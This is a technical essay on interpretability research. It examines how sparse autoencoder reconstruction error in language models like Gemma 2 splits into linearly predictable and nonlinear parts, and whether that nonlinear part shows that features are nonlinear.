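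Tiling happens to some extent in language models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds latents that specialise in particular values of a concept and together cover a curved shape. Some parts of the shape get more latents than they need, while several latents redundantly cover others. The reconstruction can still be good, so a low error doesn't mean that the SAE has recovered the shape coherently. *The Geometric Wall* argues that the shape of a layer's activations predicts how SAE error scales there. Layers also differ in other ways, such as how many features they hold, so it is hard to tell whether curvature is the cause.

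Michaud and colleagues assume throughout that features add, so even if curved features explained all of the slow decline, they would count only against the strong hypothesis, which requires features to be one-dimensional. The loss in their model also has no floor, because it goes to zero as the SAE widens, whichever of a and b is larger. But when b is 0.05, making the SAE a thousand times wider removes less than a third of the loss, and such a slow decline would be easy to mistake for a floor.

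### How much the error harms predictions

The error might also have an unusual effect on the model. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with adding random errors of the same length. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions much more, and he called the errors "pathological". If SAEs left out details at random, one wouldn't expect the omissions to be so harmful.

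Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but thought the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a random error lies mostly along directions that the model hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim tried two replacements: the difference between two real activations from other texts, and the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. At layer 6, both did about as much harm as the SAE error. At other layers, their effects were generally closer to that of the SAE error than the effects of Gurnee's random errors were, but the match varied considerably. Engels and colleagues summarise this work by saying that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the result.

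An earlier attempt at a better baseline was also flawed. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) found that pushing one activation towards another affected the output more than pushing it towards a random vector. But moving from x towards a target means adding a multiple of the target minus x, which removes some of the original activation as well as adding some of the target. Heimersheim later wrote that he had become less confident in the result.

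If features are directions, the difference between two activations is a sum of feature vectors, some with negative coefficients. An SAE error made up of missing features could therefore be about as harmful as this baseline, with nothing nonlinear involved. But random vectors with the right covariance are also about as harmful, so the experiment can't distinguish missing features from noise with that covariance.

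Heimersheim and Mendel's other finding, which is harder to explain away, is that GPT-2's output barely changes when a real activation moves a short distance in a random direction. In some cases this plateau lasts until the activation has turned by about 40 degrees. Random activations have no such plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) added up SAE latents to build artificial activations with realistic statistics and geometry, and these lacked plateaus too. Real activations are evidently more than a "bag of SAE latents", but the difference could be in which latents occur together, and that would be compatible with the latents simply adding together.

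The error can also contain information necessary for a model's performance. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied how Gemma 2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. Deleting the SAE errors from the relevant circuit completely eliminated the model's performance on this task, but restoring a small group of SAE latents in later layers recovered it. One explanation is that the model builds some features gradually over several layers, so an SAE for a single layer is trained on only an unfinished version. That unfinished version need not be a direction, even though the later latents are, because the layers in between can compute nonlinear functions.

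### The same tokens at every width

Engels and colleagues found that even a much wider SAE mostly does badly on the same tokens as a small one, rather than fixing some tokens and spoiling others. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60. For each pair of widths, they tried to predict the squared length of the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's squared error length by a constant. The R² was high overall, though it fell as the widths grew further apart.

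Researchers can use a smaller SAE's errors to estimate which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct poorly before they train it. Engels and colleagues explain this pattern with two sources of error that wider dictionaries barely affect. One is a dense component, a part of the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions. The other is introduced error, which the SAE makes on features it has already learned. If these make up most of the error in an SAE with 16,000 latents, a larger SAE will have a slightly smaller version of the same error.

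Ordinary features could produce the same pattern. A feature that ranks two-millionth in frequency has no latent of its own in an SAE with 16,000 latents or in one with a million, so tokens with that feature are hard for both SAEs to reconstruct. Tokens with unusually many features are also hard to reconstruct at every width if the number of active latents stays the same. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why tokens later in a text have higher errors. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text to reduce the effect of position, but a token late in a dense legal argument may still have many more features than one late in a shopping list.

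## Splitting the error into a linearly predictable part and a remainder

The size of an SAE's error is weak evidence of what the error contains. Engels and colleagues therefore split each error vector into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Both parts were large. In the two layers with the most SAEs to compare, only the linearly predictable part was smaller in SAEs with wider dictionaries.

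### Fitting the regression

The split needs a trained SAE and a large sample of activations. For each activation x, Engels and colleagues compute SaeError(x) = x − Sae(x), where Sae(x) is the reconstruction, written x̂ in the first section. They then fit the regression described there, which finds the matrix b∗ that brings b∗x as close as possible to SaeError(x) on average. (The regression also has a constant, which their formulas leave out.) The two parts of the error are

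linear error = b∗x

nonlinear error = SaeError(x) − b∗x

so every activation is the sum of a reconstruction, a linear error and a nonlinear error.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, each storing one feature. The first feature, from the earlier threshold example, takes the values 0, 0.8 and 1.6 equally often, and the SAE reconstructs them as 0, 0 and 1.6. The second feature takes the values 0 and 3 equally often, independently of the first. The SAE has no latent for the second feature and always returns its mean, 1.5.

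The error in the second coordinate is that coordinate minus 1.5, so the regression predicts it perfectly. In the first coordinate, as before, no straight line predicts the errors better than their average does. The linear error therefore contains the missing feature, while the nonlinear error contains the errors caused by the threshold, minus their average.

Here, "linear" and "nonlinear" describe the errors, not the features behind them. In the earlier example of French quotations, the network added the vector (0.8, −0.6, 0) only when French and quotation marks occurred together, so its features didn't combine as a sum. But the dot product of the activation with that vector is 1 when the vector is present and 0 when it isn't. So if an SAE reconstructed French and quotation marks correctly but missed the extra vector, its error would be entirely linear.

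The nonlinear error measures how far the SAE is from being a linear function on the sample. Since the error is x minus Sae(x), the best linear prediction of the error is x minus the best linear prediction of Sae(x). When we subtract this prediction from the error, x cancels, leaving the gap between the SAE's output and the best linear prediction of that output. An SAE that always returned the mean activation would have no nonlinear error, and neither would a perfect SAE. Real SAEs fall between these extremes and work by switching latents on and off, so we should expect them to have some.

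To put the nonlinear error on the same scale as the total, Engels and colleagues define

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, Sae(x) + b∗x),

which is the fraction of the activations' variance that stays unexplained after one adds the linear error to the reconstruction. In a least-squares fit, the leftover is uncorrelated with the prediction, so their variances add up. The linear error's contribution is therefore the total FVU minus FVU_nonlinear. In the two-feature example, the total FVU is 0.92, of which the nonlinear error makes up only 0.05.

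### How much of the error is linear

The first version of the study, from 2024, focused on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025 adds Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for a total of 329 SAEs. The Gemma SAEs come from Gemma Scope, and the Llama SAEs come from Llama Scope, a similar public collection with two widths per layer and 50 active latents.

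Engels and colleagues used 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public dataset. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and calculated R² on the other 97,000. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates, so predicting one error coordinate takes 3,584 weights. This gives about 42 training examples per weight, which limits overfitting.

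Across three layers of Gemma 2 2B and three of Gemma 2 9B, the R² for linearly predicting the error vector ranged from 15% to 72%, and in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 72%. R² fell as the SAE got wider and as L0 rose. Engels and colleagues hadn't expected values this high, and they infer that an SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces (groups of directions). As one remedy, they suggest giving SAEs a small extra channel that carries such directions without a sparsity constraint.

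An R² of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that half of the error is linearly predictable, because the study averages R² over coordinates. In the two-feature example, R² is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, so the average is 50%. But the second coordinate accounts for 2.25 of the total error variance of 2.39, so the regression explains 94% of it. *Dark matter* figures from different studies are even harder to compare because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, researchers have used the term for several quantities with different denominators.

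Uniform shrinkage can't account for most of the linearly predictable error. If an SAE returned every activation 10% too short, its error would be 0.1x, and the regression would predict it perfectly. Gemma Scope reconstructions are in fact about 10% shorter than the activations. But if b∗ only corrected for this, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, and their cosine similarity would be 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5, which means that only about a quarter of the predicted error's squared length lies along x.

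The reconstructions could also be short without any shrinkage. When an SAE leaves out a part of the activation that is perpendicular to the rest, the reconstruction is shorter than the activation, just as a leg of a right triangle is shorter than the hypotenuse. If the reconstruction is 10% shorter, the missing part has 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the activation's squared length, and the cosine between it and the activation is √0.19, or 0.44. Missing parts would therefore roughly account for both the shorter length and the cosine.

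### The breakdown at layer 20

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the total FVU at width W:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The exponent has to be negative. With a positive one, an SAE with 16,384 latents would have an FVU of about 59, and wider SAEs would have an even higher one. The paper fits a horizontal line at 0.122 to FVU_nonlinear because FVU_nonlinear hardly changed with width.

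The two fits divide the error into three parts. The term that shrinks as W grows comes from absent features, which a wider SAE would learn. The gap between the floors, 0.186 − 0.122 = 0.064, is linear error that remains at any width. The lower floor, 0.122, is the nonlinear error.

| Width | Total FVU | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Nonlinear share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
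| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 39% |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 49% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 56% |
| No limit | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 66% |

The linear error (absent features included) falls from 61% of the total at 16,384 latents to 44% at about a million. This matches the finding that the error vector gets harder to predict as SAEs get wider. The share falls because the linear error shrinks, not because the nonlinear error grows. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern in a sample of 100 individual tokens, where the linear errors got shorter with width while the nonlinear errors mostly kept their length.

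The FVUs seem little affected by the problem Delisle and Tan identified, in which one direction with huge variance makes the error look small. Applying their correction factor of about 3.3 for Gemma 2 9B would raise the FVU at 16,384 latents to 1.04, which is worse than always guessing the mean. The dominant direction must therefore have had less influence here, perhaps because Engels and colleagues left out the start of each passage or averaged over coordinates.

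I would trust the three columns to different degrees.

The nonlinear error comes from direct measurements at seven widths, but the split of the linear error into absent features and a permanent remainder depends on where the fitted curve levels off. The curve 0.122 + 0.867 × W^(−0.159) stays within 0.005 of the published curve at all seven widths. It levels off at 0.122, so on this curve all of the linear error eventually disappears and there is no permanent remainder of 0.064. The two curves differ by only 0.016 even at 16 million latents.

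Engels and colleagues count absent features as linear error because a wider SAE learns more features and only the linear error shrinks with width, so the newly learned features must have been in the linear error before. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The nonlinear error could also stay constant if each new latent removed some nonlinear error that its feature used to cause and added about as much through mistakes from its own threshold.

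Engels and colleagues found that FVU_nonlinear stayed flat as SAE width increased at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, it fell somewhat as width increased at a fixed L0. This second result is uncertain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers. Still, the flat trend is a finding about two middle layers, and extending it to any width is an assumption.

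FVU_nonlinear also falls when L0 rises, so it depends partly on how many active latents the researcher allows and isn't a fixed amount of material in the network that SAEs can't express. The R² for the error vector falls with L0 too, which means that extra active latents reduce the linear error by a larger fraction than the nonlinear error.

### Predicting the length of the error

Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the squared length of the error from the activation x. This regression finds one vector a for which the dot product a·x, plus a constant, is as close as possible to ‖SaeError(x)‖². It did much better than the regression that predicts the full error vector. They report an R² of 70% to 95% across widths, L0s, layers and models, and 86% to 95% for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

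At first this looks strange, because a squared length is a sum of squares and a dot product contains no squares. But if a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are either on or off, its squared length is a linear function of it. Suppose

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …,

where the directions yᵢ are perpendicular and have length one, and each wᵢ is either 0 or a fixed strength sᵢ. By Pythagoras, ‖x‖² = w₁² + w₂² + … . When feature i is off, wᵢ² and sᵢwᵢ are both 0. When it is on, both are sᵢ². So wᵢ² always equals sᵢwᵢ, and

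‖x‖² = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … = a·x, with a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …

The prediction is exact regardless of how often the features are on or which ones occur together. For example, if French has strength 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and quotation marks have strength 2 and direction (0, 0, 1), then a is (3, 4, 2).

| Features present | Activation | Squared length | a·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
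| French | (3, 4, 0) | 25 | 25 |
| Quotation marks | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Both | (3, 4, 2) | 29 | 29 |

The same argument works for the error of an SAE that reconstructs some of these features perfectly and misses the others. The vector a then includes only the missing features, so its dot product with x does not depend on the features that the SAE has learned.

Real features vary in strength, so wᵢ² is no longer proportional to wᵢ. Engels and colleagues work out a case in which each value follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events. With an average of 1, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 37%, 37%, 18% and 6%. The averages of w, w², w³ and w⁴ are 1, 2, 5 and 15. The covariance of w and w² is therefore 5 − 1 × 2 = 3, and their variances are 2 − 1² = 1 and 15 − 2² = 11. The correlation is 3/√11, or about 0.90.

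The appendix gives the correlation for this case as 6/√66, or about 0.73, but this is an arithmetic error. The paper's own formula gives 6/√44, or about 0.90. The correction helps the paper's argument because it raises R² from 0.55 to 0.82, which means the test works despite a fair amount of variation in feature strength.

The result is less clear when feature directions overlap, as they do in superposition. Every pair of active features then adds 2wᵢwⱼ(yᵢ·yⱼ) to the squared length, and a dot product can't reproduce this term exactly. Engels and colleagues argue that the approximation remains good if the overlaps are small and the features rarely occur together. They checked this on the reconstructions of an SAE with 131,000 latents, where the directions are known. The dot product of the regression vector a with each latent's direction was roughly the latent's average value, as their argument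 implies.

For SAEs with an L0 of about 50, the R² for the error's length was low in the first few layers, rose to between 0.8 and 0.95 for most of the model's depth, and dropped steeply in the last few layers. Engels and colleagues also tried simpler predictors: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's loss on the token. These did much worse than the full activation, except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better. This exception isn't very surprising, because early layers mostly process tokens one at a time.

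Absent features would explain why the lengths of the errors are so predictable, and why they become less predictable as SAEs widen. Wider SAEs have fewer absent features, so the rest of the error makes up a larger share of the total.

### Comparing the two parts with the length test

If the linear error contains the absent features, its length should be easier to predict from x than the nonlinear error's. For all 329 SAEs, Engels and colleagues measured how well x predicts the length of the activation, the reconstruction, the whole error and its two parts. They left out one or two results with an R² of zero or less as probable numerical failures. The lengths of the nonlinear error and the whole error, which contains it, were notably harder to predict than the linear error's. They conclude that the nonlinear error isn't a sparse sum of linear features.

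The conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't imply that the network stores something nonlinear. In the two-feature example, the nonlinear error comes from an ordinary direction and a threshold. The error's squared length is about 0.07 when the feature is at 0, 0.28 at 0.8, and 0.07 again at 1.6, so a straight line can't predict the squared length either.

The length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable. Engels and colleagues call this reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis, since a sum of many one-dimensional features would produce it. But so would activations with no features at all, if their average is far from zero. Let x = μ + z, where μ is a fixed vector and z is Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction. Then

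‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·z + ‖z‖².

The middle term is linear in x, and when μ is long it accounts for most of the variation in the sum. If q is the squared length of μ divided by the total variance of the noise, R² is 2q/(2q + 1). This is zero when μ = 0, 0.91 when q = 5, and 0.95 when q = 10.

Subtracting the mean from every activation before measuring its length would separate the two cases. The squared length of x − μ is ‖x‖² − 2μ·x + ‖μ‖². For perpendicular on-off features, every term is linear in x or constant, so the prediction remains perfect. For Gaussian noise, R² would drop to zero. Without this control, the high score for activations is weak evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis.

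### Training second SAEs on the error

If the linear error contains more ordinary features, an SAE should also find it easier to reconstruct. Engels and colleagues took an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, and trained one new SAE on its linear errors and another on its nonlinear errors. They chose this SAE because the two parts of its error were about equally long. (The fitted curves would make the linear part about a quarter longer, so the fits and this measurement don't agree exactly.)

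Both new SAEs had stopped improving after about 100 million tokens. The one trained on linear errors left 54% of their variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear errors left 59%. Engels and colleagues had predicted that nonlinear errors would be harder to reconstruct, but the difference is small, and both SAEs did much worse than the original, which left about 31% of the variance in whole activations unexplained.

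They also compared how interpretable the new latents were. They gave a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, texts that strongly activated a latent, and it generated an explanation of what the texts had in common. The model then used only this explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other texts. For each of 1,000 latents per SAE, the test included 70 texts on which the latent was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 50 on which it wasn't. Scores were about five percentage points higher for latents from the linear error, at every level of activation.

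This comparison looks at the latents themselves, which partly avoids a weakness of the first one. The linear error may also contain a dense component, which an SAE would reconstruct badly. That component would raise the FVU of the SAE trained on linear errors and hide part of the difference between the two SAEs.

I find the similarity of the two SAEs

 as informative as the difference between them. The SAE trained on nonlinear errors still explained 41% of their variance, and its latents were only slightly less interpretable. Pure noise with no preferred directions wouldn't give that result. One possibility is that the nonlinear error contains directions that the original SAE already knows, which appear there whenever it gets their values wrong. In that case the second SAE would learn some of the same features again, and its latents would be interpretable for that reason. The experiment also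 used only one original SAE, so a gap of five points may not hold at other widths or layers.

### The effect on next-token predictions

Finally, Engels and colleagues tested how much each part of the error affects the model's predictions. They replaced activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus one of the two parts, and measured the next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token. Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, and using the reconstruction alone raises it to 2.4. If adding the linear error lowers it to 2.2, the linear error has removed half of the increase.

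They ran this test on every SAE at that layer with an L0 of about 60 or a width of about 16,000. They compared each component's recovery with two measures of its size: its length and the variance it explains beyond the reconstruction. Components generally recovered about as much as their size would suggest, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more.

The nonlinear error therefore matters when reconstructions replace activations, but the test can't show where it comes from. Suppose an SAE reconstructs the French feature at 4 when the network stored it at 5. Restoring the missing fifth will improve the model's predictions whether the SAE lost it through a bad threshold or because the feature has a shape that latents can't capture.

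Nobody seems to have combined this split with tests of particular behaviours. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* found that deleting SAE errors destroyed Gemma 2 2B's subject–verb agreement, but it treated each error as a whole. If most of the effect came from the linear error, features that the SAE hadn't learned could explain it. If most came from the nonlinear error, the reconstruction might have been distorted enough to disrupt the later layers. This second explanation fits less well with the fact that the errors also carried information about the particular prompt.

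### Tests on other SAEs

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B on text from a single domain and compares them with Gemma Scope, using the same regression to split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. Its SAEs explain roughly 15% to 20% more of the variance at every L0. One would expect this if much of the error comes from features the SAEs have no latents for, since a narrower range of text contains fewer features for the same number of latents to cover. But Engels and colleagues studied the same models, so the comparison can't show whether the split is similar in other models.

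Some evidence also suggests that errors depend more on the activations than on the method of decomposing them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer (the part of a model that moves information between tokens) with many simple units, only a few of which are active at once. An SAE reconstructs the layer's output from the output itself, while Lorsa predicts it from the layer's input. Lorsa's errors were generally larger, but in Pythia-160M, a small language model, the lengths of the two methods' errors were correlated across about 10,000 tokens, so some tokens are apparently hard for both. These tokens may contain many rare features or something that neither method can express, and comparing error lengths doesn't distinguish these explanations.

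Engels and colleagues have published their code, and the regression needs only a trained SAE and a few hundred thousand activations, but there appear to be no published results for newer collections such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. The evidence for a flat nonlinear floor of 0.122 therefore still comes from the Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of one model, though one layer of a smaller model from the same family behaves similarly.

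## Whether the nonlinear error shows nonlinear features

A large nonlinear error suggests a simple argument against the linear representation hypothesis:

1. Part of the SAE error is not a linear function of the activation.
2. If all features were directions that add up, the whole error would be a linear function of the activation.
3. So some features are not directions, or they don't add up.

Engels and colleagues don't infer nonlinear features from nonlinear error, but it is an easy inference to make. The error analysis in *Resurrecting the Salmon* is meant to measure how much of the error is unlearned linear structure and how much is "fundamentally nonlinear", as if those were the only options. The paper's SAEs for clinical text had smaller errors than Gemma Scope's, but a larger share of their error was nonlinear.

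The regressions in the previous section support the first premise well, since none came close to predicting the whole error, but the second premise is false.

### Linear features that leave nonlinear error

In this made-up example, a network stores one feature along one direction, and the feature takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The SAE has a latent with the same direction. The latent's threshold lies between 1 and 2, so the SAE reconstructs 1 as 0 and the other values exactly.

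| Feature value | SAE's value | Error | Best linear prediction | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The feature's value has a variance of 5/4, the error has a variance of 3/16, and their covariance is −1/8. R² is therefore (1/8)² / (5/4 × 3/16) = 1/15. The other 14/15 of the error's variance is nonlinear, although the network could hardly be more linear. (The earlier threshold example had an R² of exactly zero because the deleted value was in the middle of the range.)

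Linear features can leave nonlinear error even when the SAE gets every feature it has learned right. Suppose the features are the three directions from the first section, which are 120 degrees apart, and each token has either no feature or exactly one, at a value of 1, with all four cases equally common. The SAE has latents for the first two directions only. The third direction has a dot product of −0.5 with each of them, so when the third feature is present, ReLU correctly sets both latents to zero. The error is the third feature's vector in that case and zero in the other three.

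The best linear prediction explains only 8/9 of this error's variance. Perfect prediction would require a linear probe that recovers the third feature, and no such probe exists for three features in two dimensions. The remaining 1/9 appears as nonlinear error even though the features are linearly represented, because they are not all linearly accessible.

### A property of the reconstruction

As the previous section showed, the nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's *output* that isn't linear in x, with the sign reversed. This identity and the made-up examples around it are elementary algebra, not findings from the literature, but they are enough to determine what the nonlinear error can measure.

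Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, and one can compress the data by keeping only the first few components. The reconstruction is x multiplied by a matrix, plus a constant, so its nonlinear error is zero on any data. For example, if points lie evenly around a circle and we keep only the first coordinate, the error is the second coordinate. This error is linear in x, even though the feature is curved and the reconstruction has lost half of the feature's variance.

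By contrast, an SAE that tiles the same circle with four evenly spaced latents, only one of them active at a time, leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, and most of that is nonlinear.

| Data | Method | Nonlinear share of the error's variance |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, values 0 to 3 | Threshold deletes the value 1 | 93% |
| Three overlapping directions | Latent for the third is missing | 11% |
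| Circle | Four latents, one active at a time | 82% |
| Circle | First principal component only | 0% |

A reader couldn't tell from the last column alone which data were curved. An SAE that switches latents on and off will leave nonlinear error on both curved and straight features, so nonlinear error is very weak evidence about which kind the network uses.

### A dense component and introduced error

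Engels and colleagues propose a different account of the two parts. They start from the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis and write the activation as

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + Dense(x),

where each yᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ its value, and only a few values are nonzero at once. The last term is the dense component. It could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features like those in small recurrent networks, or anything else that doesn't fit into a few directions. An SAE with m latents learns the m most common features and gets their values and directions slightly wrong. Its error then has three parts:

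SaeError(x) = dense component + introduced error + absent features.

They assume that no linear function of x predicts any of the introduced error. If the dense component and the absent features also lie in a subspace perpendicular to the features the SAE has learned, the regression can recover both perfectly, and its residual, the nonlinear error, is exactly the introduced error. Otherwise, the regression misses part of them too, and the nonlinear error is only an upper bound on the introduced error. From this they infer that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, while the linear error is mostly absent features and the dense component.

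Contrary to the simple argument, any nonlinear features belong to the dense component, which on this account sits mainly in the *linear* error. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, we would look for them in the 0.064 of linear error that seems to remain however wide the autoencoder is, rather than in the 0.122 of nonlinear error. But the 0.064 depends on where a fitted curve levels off, and another curve that fits equally well gives zero.

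The assumption that a linear probe can't predict introduced error is too strong. If an SAE reconstructs the value of a French feature 10% too low every time, the error is a tenth of the French component, and a linear probe for French predicts it. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if such errors are common, their method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense component.

### The synthetic check

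To test this account, they needed activations whose ingredients they knew. They took the reconstructions of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, which are sparse sums of known directions by construction, and treated them as if they were the network's activations. They then passed them through the SAE again and controlled each source of error separately:

- Masking some of the latents imitated absent features.
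- Adding Gaussian noise to the input imitated a dense component.
- Adding Gaussian noise to the output imitated introduced error.

Finally, they estimated the last two amounts from the regression and compared them with the amounts of noise that they had added.

| Noise added to | Correlation with estimated dense component | Correlation with estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
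| Output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method clearly distinguishes the two kinds of noise. However, the output noise was random, so it could not be predicted from x. A real SAE's error is a function of x, and the assumption rules out the possibility that this function is partly linear. The simulation also contained no curved or interacting features, so it can't show which part of the error would contain them.

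The check failed when Engels and colleagues built activations from random directions instead. They used 100,000 random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and masked some of them to imitate absent features. They added no noise, so the estimated introduced error should have been zero however many features they masked, but it was zero only at the ends of the masking range. As they masked more features, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear error together fell and then rose, following a parabola.

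A short calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the features are independent, the SAE reconstructs those that carry a share q of the variance, and the variance of both the reconstructed part and the missing part is spread evenly over all the dimensions. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then (1 − q) times the mean-centered activation. This leaves a fraction q(1 − q) of the total variance unexplained, which is zero when the SAE reconstructs everything or nothing and reaches a quarter when it reconstructs half. As with the three overlapping directions, a linear function of the sum can't separate the missing features from the others.

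At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs with 16,384 latents and about a million latents explain 69% and 78% of the variance. The formula gives nonlinear errors of 0.21 and 0.17, and the measured value is 0.122. Missing directions could therefore produce more nonlinear error than was measured, even if the SAEs made no mistakes on the features they learned. They probably don't explain all of it, since the formula predicts a clear decline with width and the measured values are flat. Real features are also less evenly spread than random vectors.

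Engels and colleagues suggest that the random test failed because random vectors lack the structure of SAE latents, and other work has found random vectors to be a poor substitute for real activations. But SAE latents may be too favourable a substitute. A linear probe and a threshold could find any of them, because the SAE's encoder itself uses a linear map and a threshold. The features that an SAE has missed may not be as easy to detect.

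Another test has a similar weakness. If introduced error persists as SAEs get wider, the nonlinear error of a small SAE should help predict the size of a wider SAE's error on the same token. Adding the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error as a second predictor did reduce the unexplained variance, by up to 5%. But error from a curved feature that no SAE reconstructs well would persist in the same way.

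### A better search for the right latents

If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, a better SAE should have less of it. The obvious part to improve is the encoder, which has to pick all the latents and their values in a single step. In the example with three directions 120 degrees apart, when two were present, dot products followed by ReLU recovered each at half strength, so the reconstruction would be half as long as the activation. A search over possible values would have reconstructed the activation exactly with the same two latents.

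O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, study the difference between the best code an encoder can give and the best code a separate search for each activation would find. They call it the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the computation of searching over its training. They consider N features stored as directions in M dimensions, with at most K features active at once. M is smaller than N but large enough for a search to recover every feature. They prove that an SAE's encoder must have a gap in this setting whenever K is at least 2. The encoder's scores are weighted sums of only M numbers, so they can't vary freely over N dimensions, and applying the same simple function to each score doesn't make up for this. In the formal treatment in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026),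 the gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

The theorem guarantees that a gap exists, but not that it is large. In a small simulation with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time, O'Neill and colleagues gave every method the true directions. Feature values from an encoder with an extra hidden layer correlated nearly 10% better with the true values than those from a standard SAE encoder. A search that started from the SAE's values did best. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

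Engels and colleagues tried such a search on the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60. They kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that starts with no latents. At each step, it adds the latent whose direction best matches the remaining error, then adjusts the values of the latents chosen so far. For each token, they stopped the algorithm when it had chosen as many latents as the original encoder had used.

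The greedy search cut the total FVU by 3% to 5%, but FVU_nonlinear hardly changed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the search mainly corrects "easy" linear errors such as shrunken values. Encoder errors therefore don't seem to be the main source of the nonlinear error, at least not those that a greedy search would reduce.

That still leaves most of the ways an SAE could introduce error. Pursuit can't correct a latent's direction. If the SAE has learned the French direction 11 degrees off, as in the first section, French will leave an error at any value of that latent. O'Neill and colleagues found some evidence that the dictionary matters. On GPT-2 small, they trained an SAE and a version with an extra hidden layer in the encoder, and let each learn its own dictionary. The version with the extra layer had about 10% less error (0.055 against 0.061 of the variance) with 31 active latents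 instead of 36. This comparison used the older L1 penalty, which shrinks latent values, and it measured only the total error. Nobody appears to have repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error with a stronger encoder that learns its own dictionary.

Pursuit also keeps the limit on the number of latents, so even a perfect search has to leave something out when a token has more features than the limit allows. Which features it leaves out depends on which others are present. For example, a French feature with a strength of 1 may be kept on a token with few other features and dropped on a token with many. That makes the reconstruction a nonlinear function of the activation, which by the identity above is enough to produce nonlinear error. The search does nothing to make the reconstruction more linear, so the reconstruction can get closer to the activation without losing any nonlinear error.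 The number of active latents does seem to affect nonlinear error, since FVU_nonlinear fell as L0 rose.

### Predicting the nonlinear error from other SAEs

In each layer, the attention and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks add their outputs to the residual stream from the previous layer. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the residual stream and for both blocks. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the output of one SAE at a time.

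| SAE whose output predicts the error | Nonlinear error explained |
|---|---|
| Earlier components | 4% to 14% |
| The layer-20 SAE itself | 50% |

Earlier components also explained 6% to 10% of the total error. This may help researchers who trace computations through a model and currently have to include large error terms.

Engels and colleagues warn that the 50% may mislead, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of the SAE's output. By the identity, the nonlinear error equals a linear function of the activation, minus the SAE's output. A regression given both the activation and the SAE's output would therefore predict the nonlinear error perfectly, for any network and any SAE.

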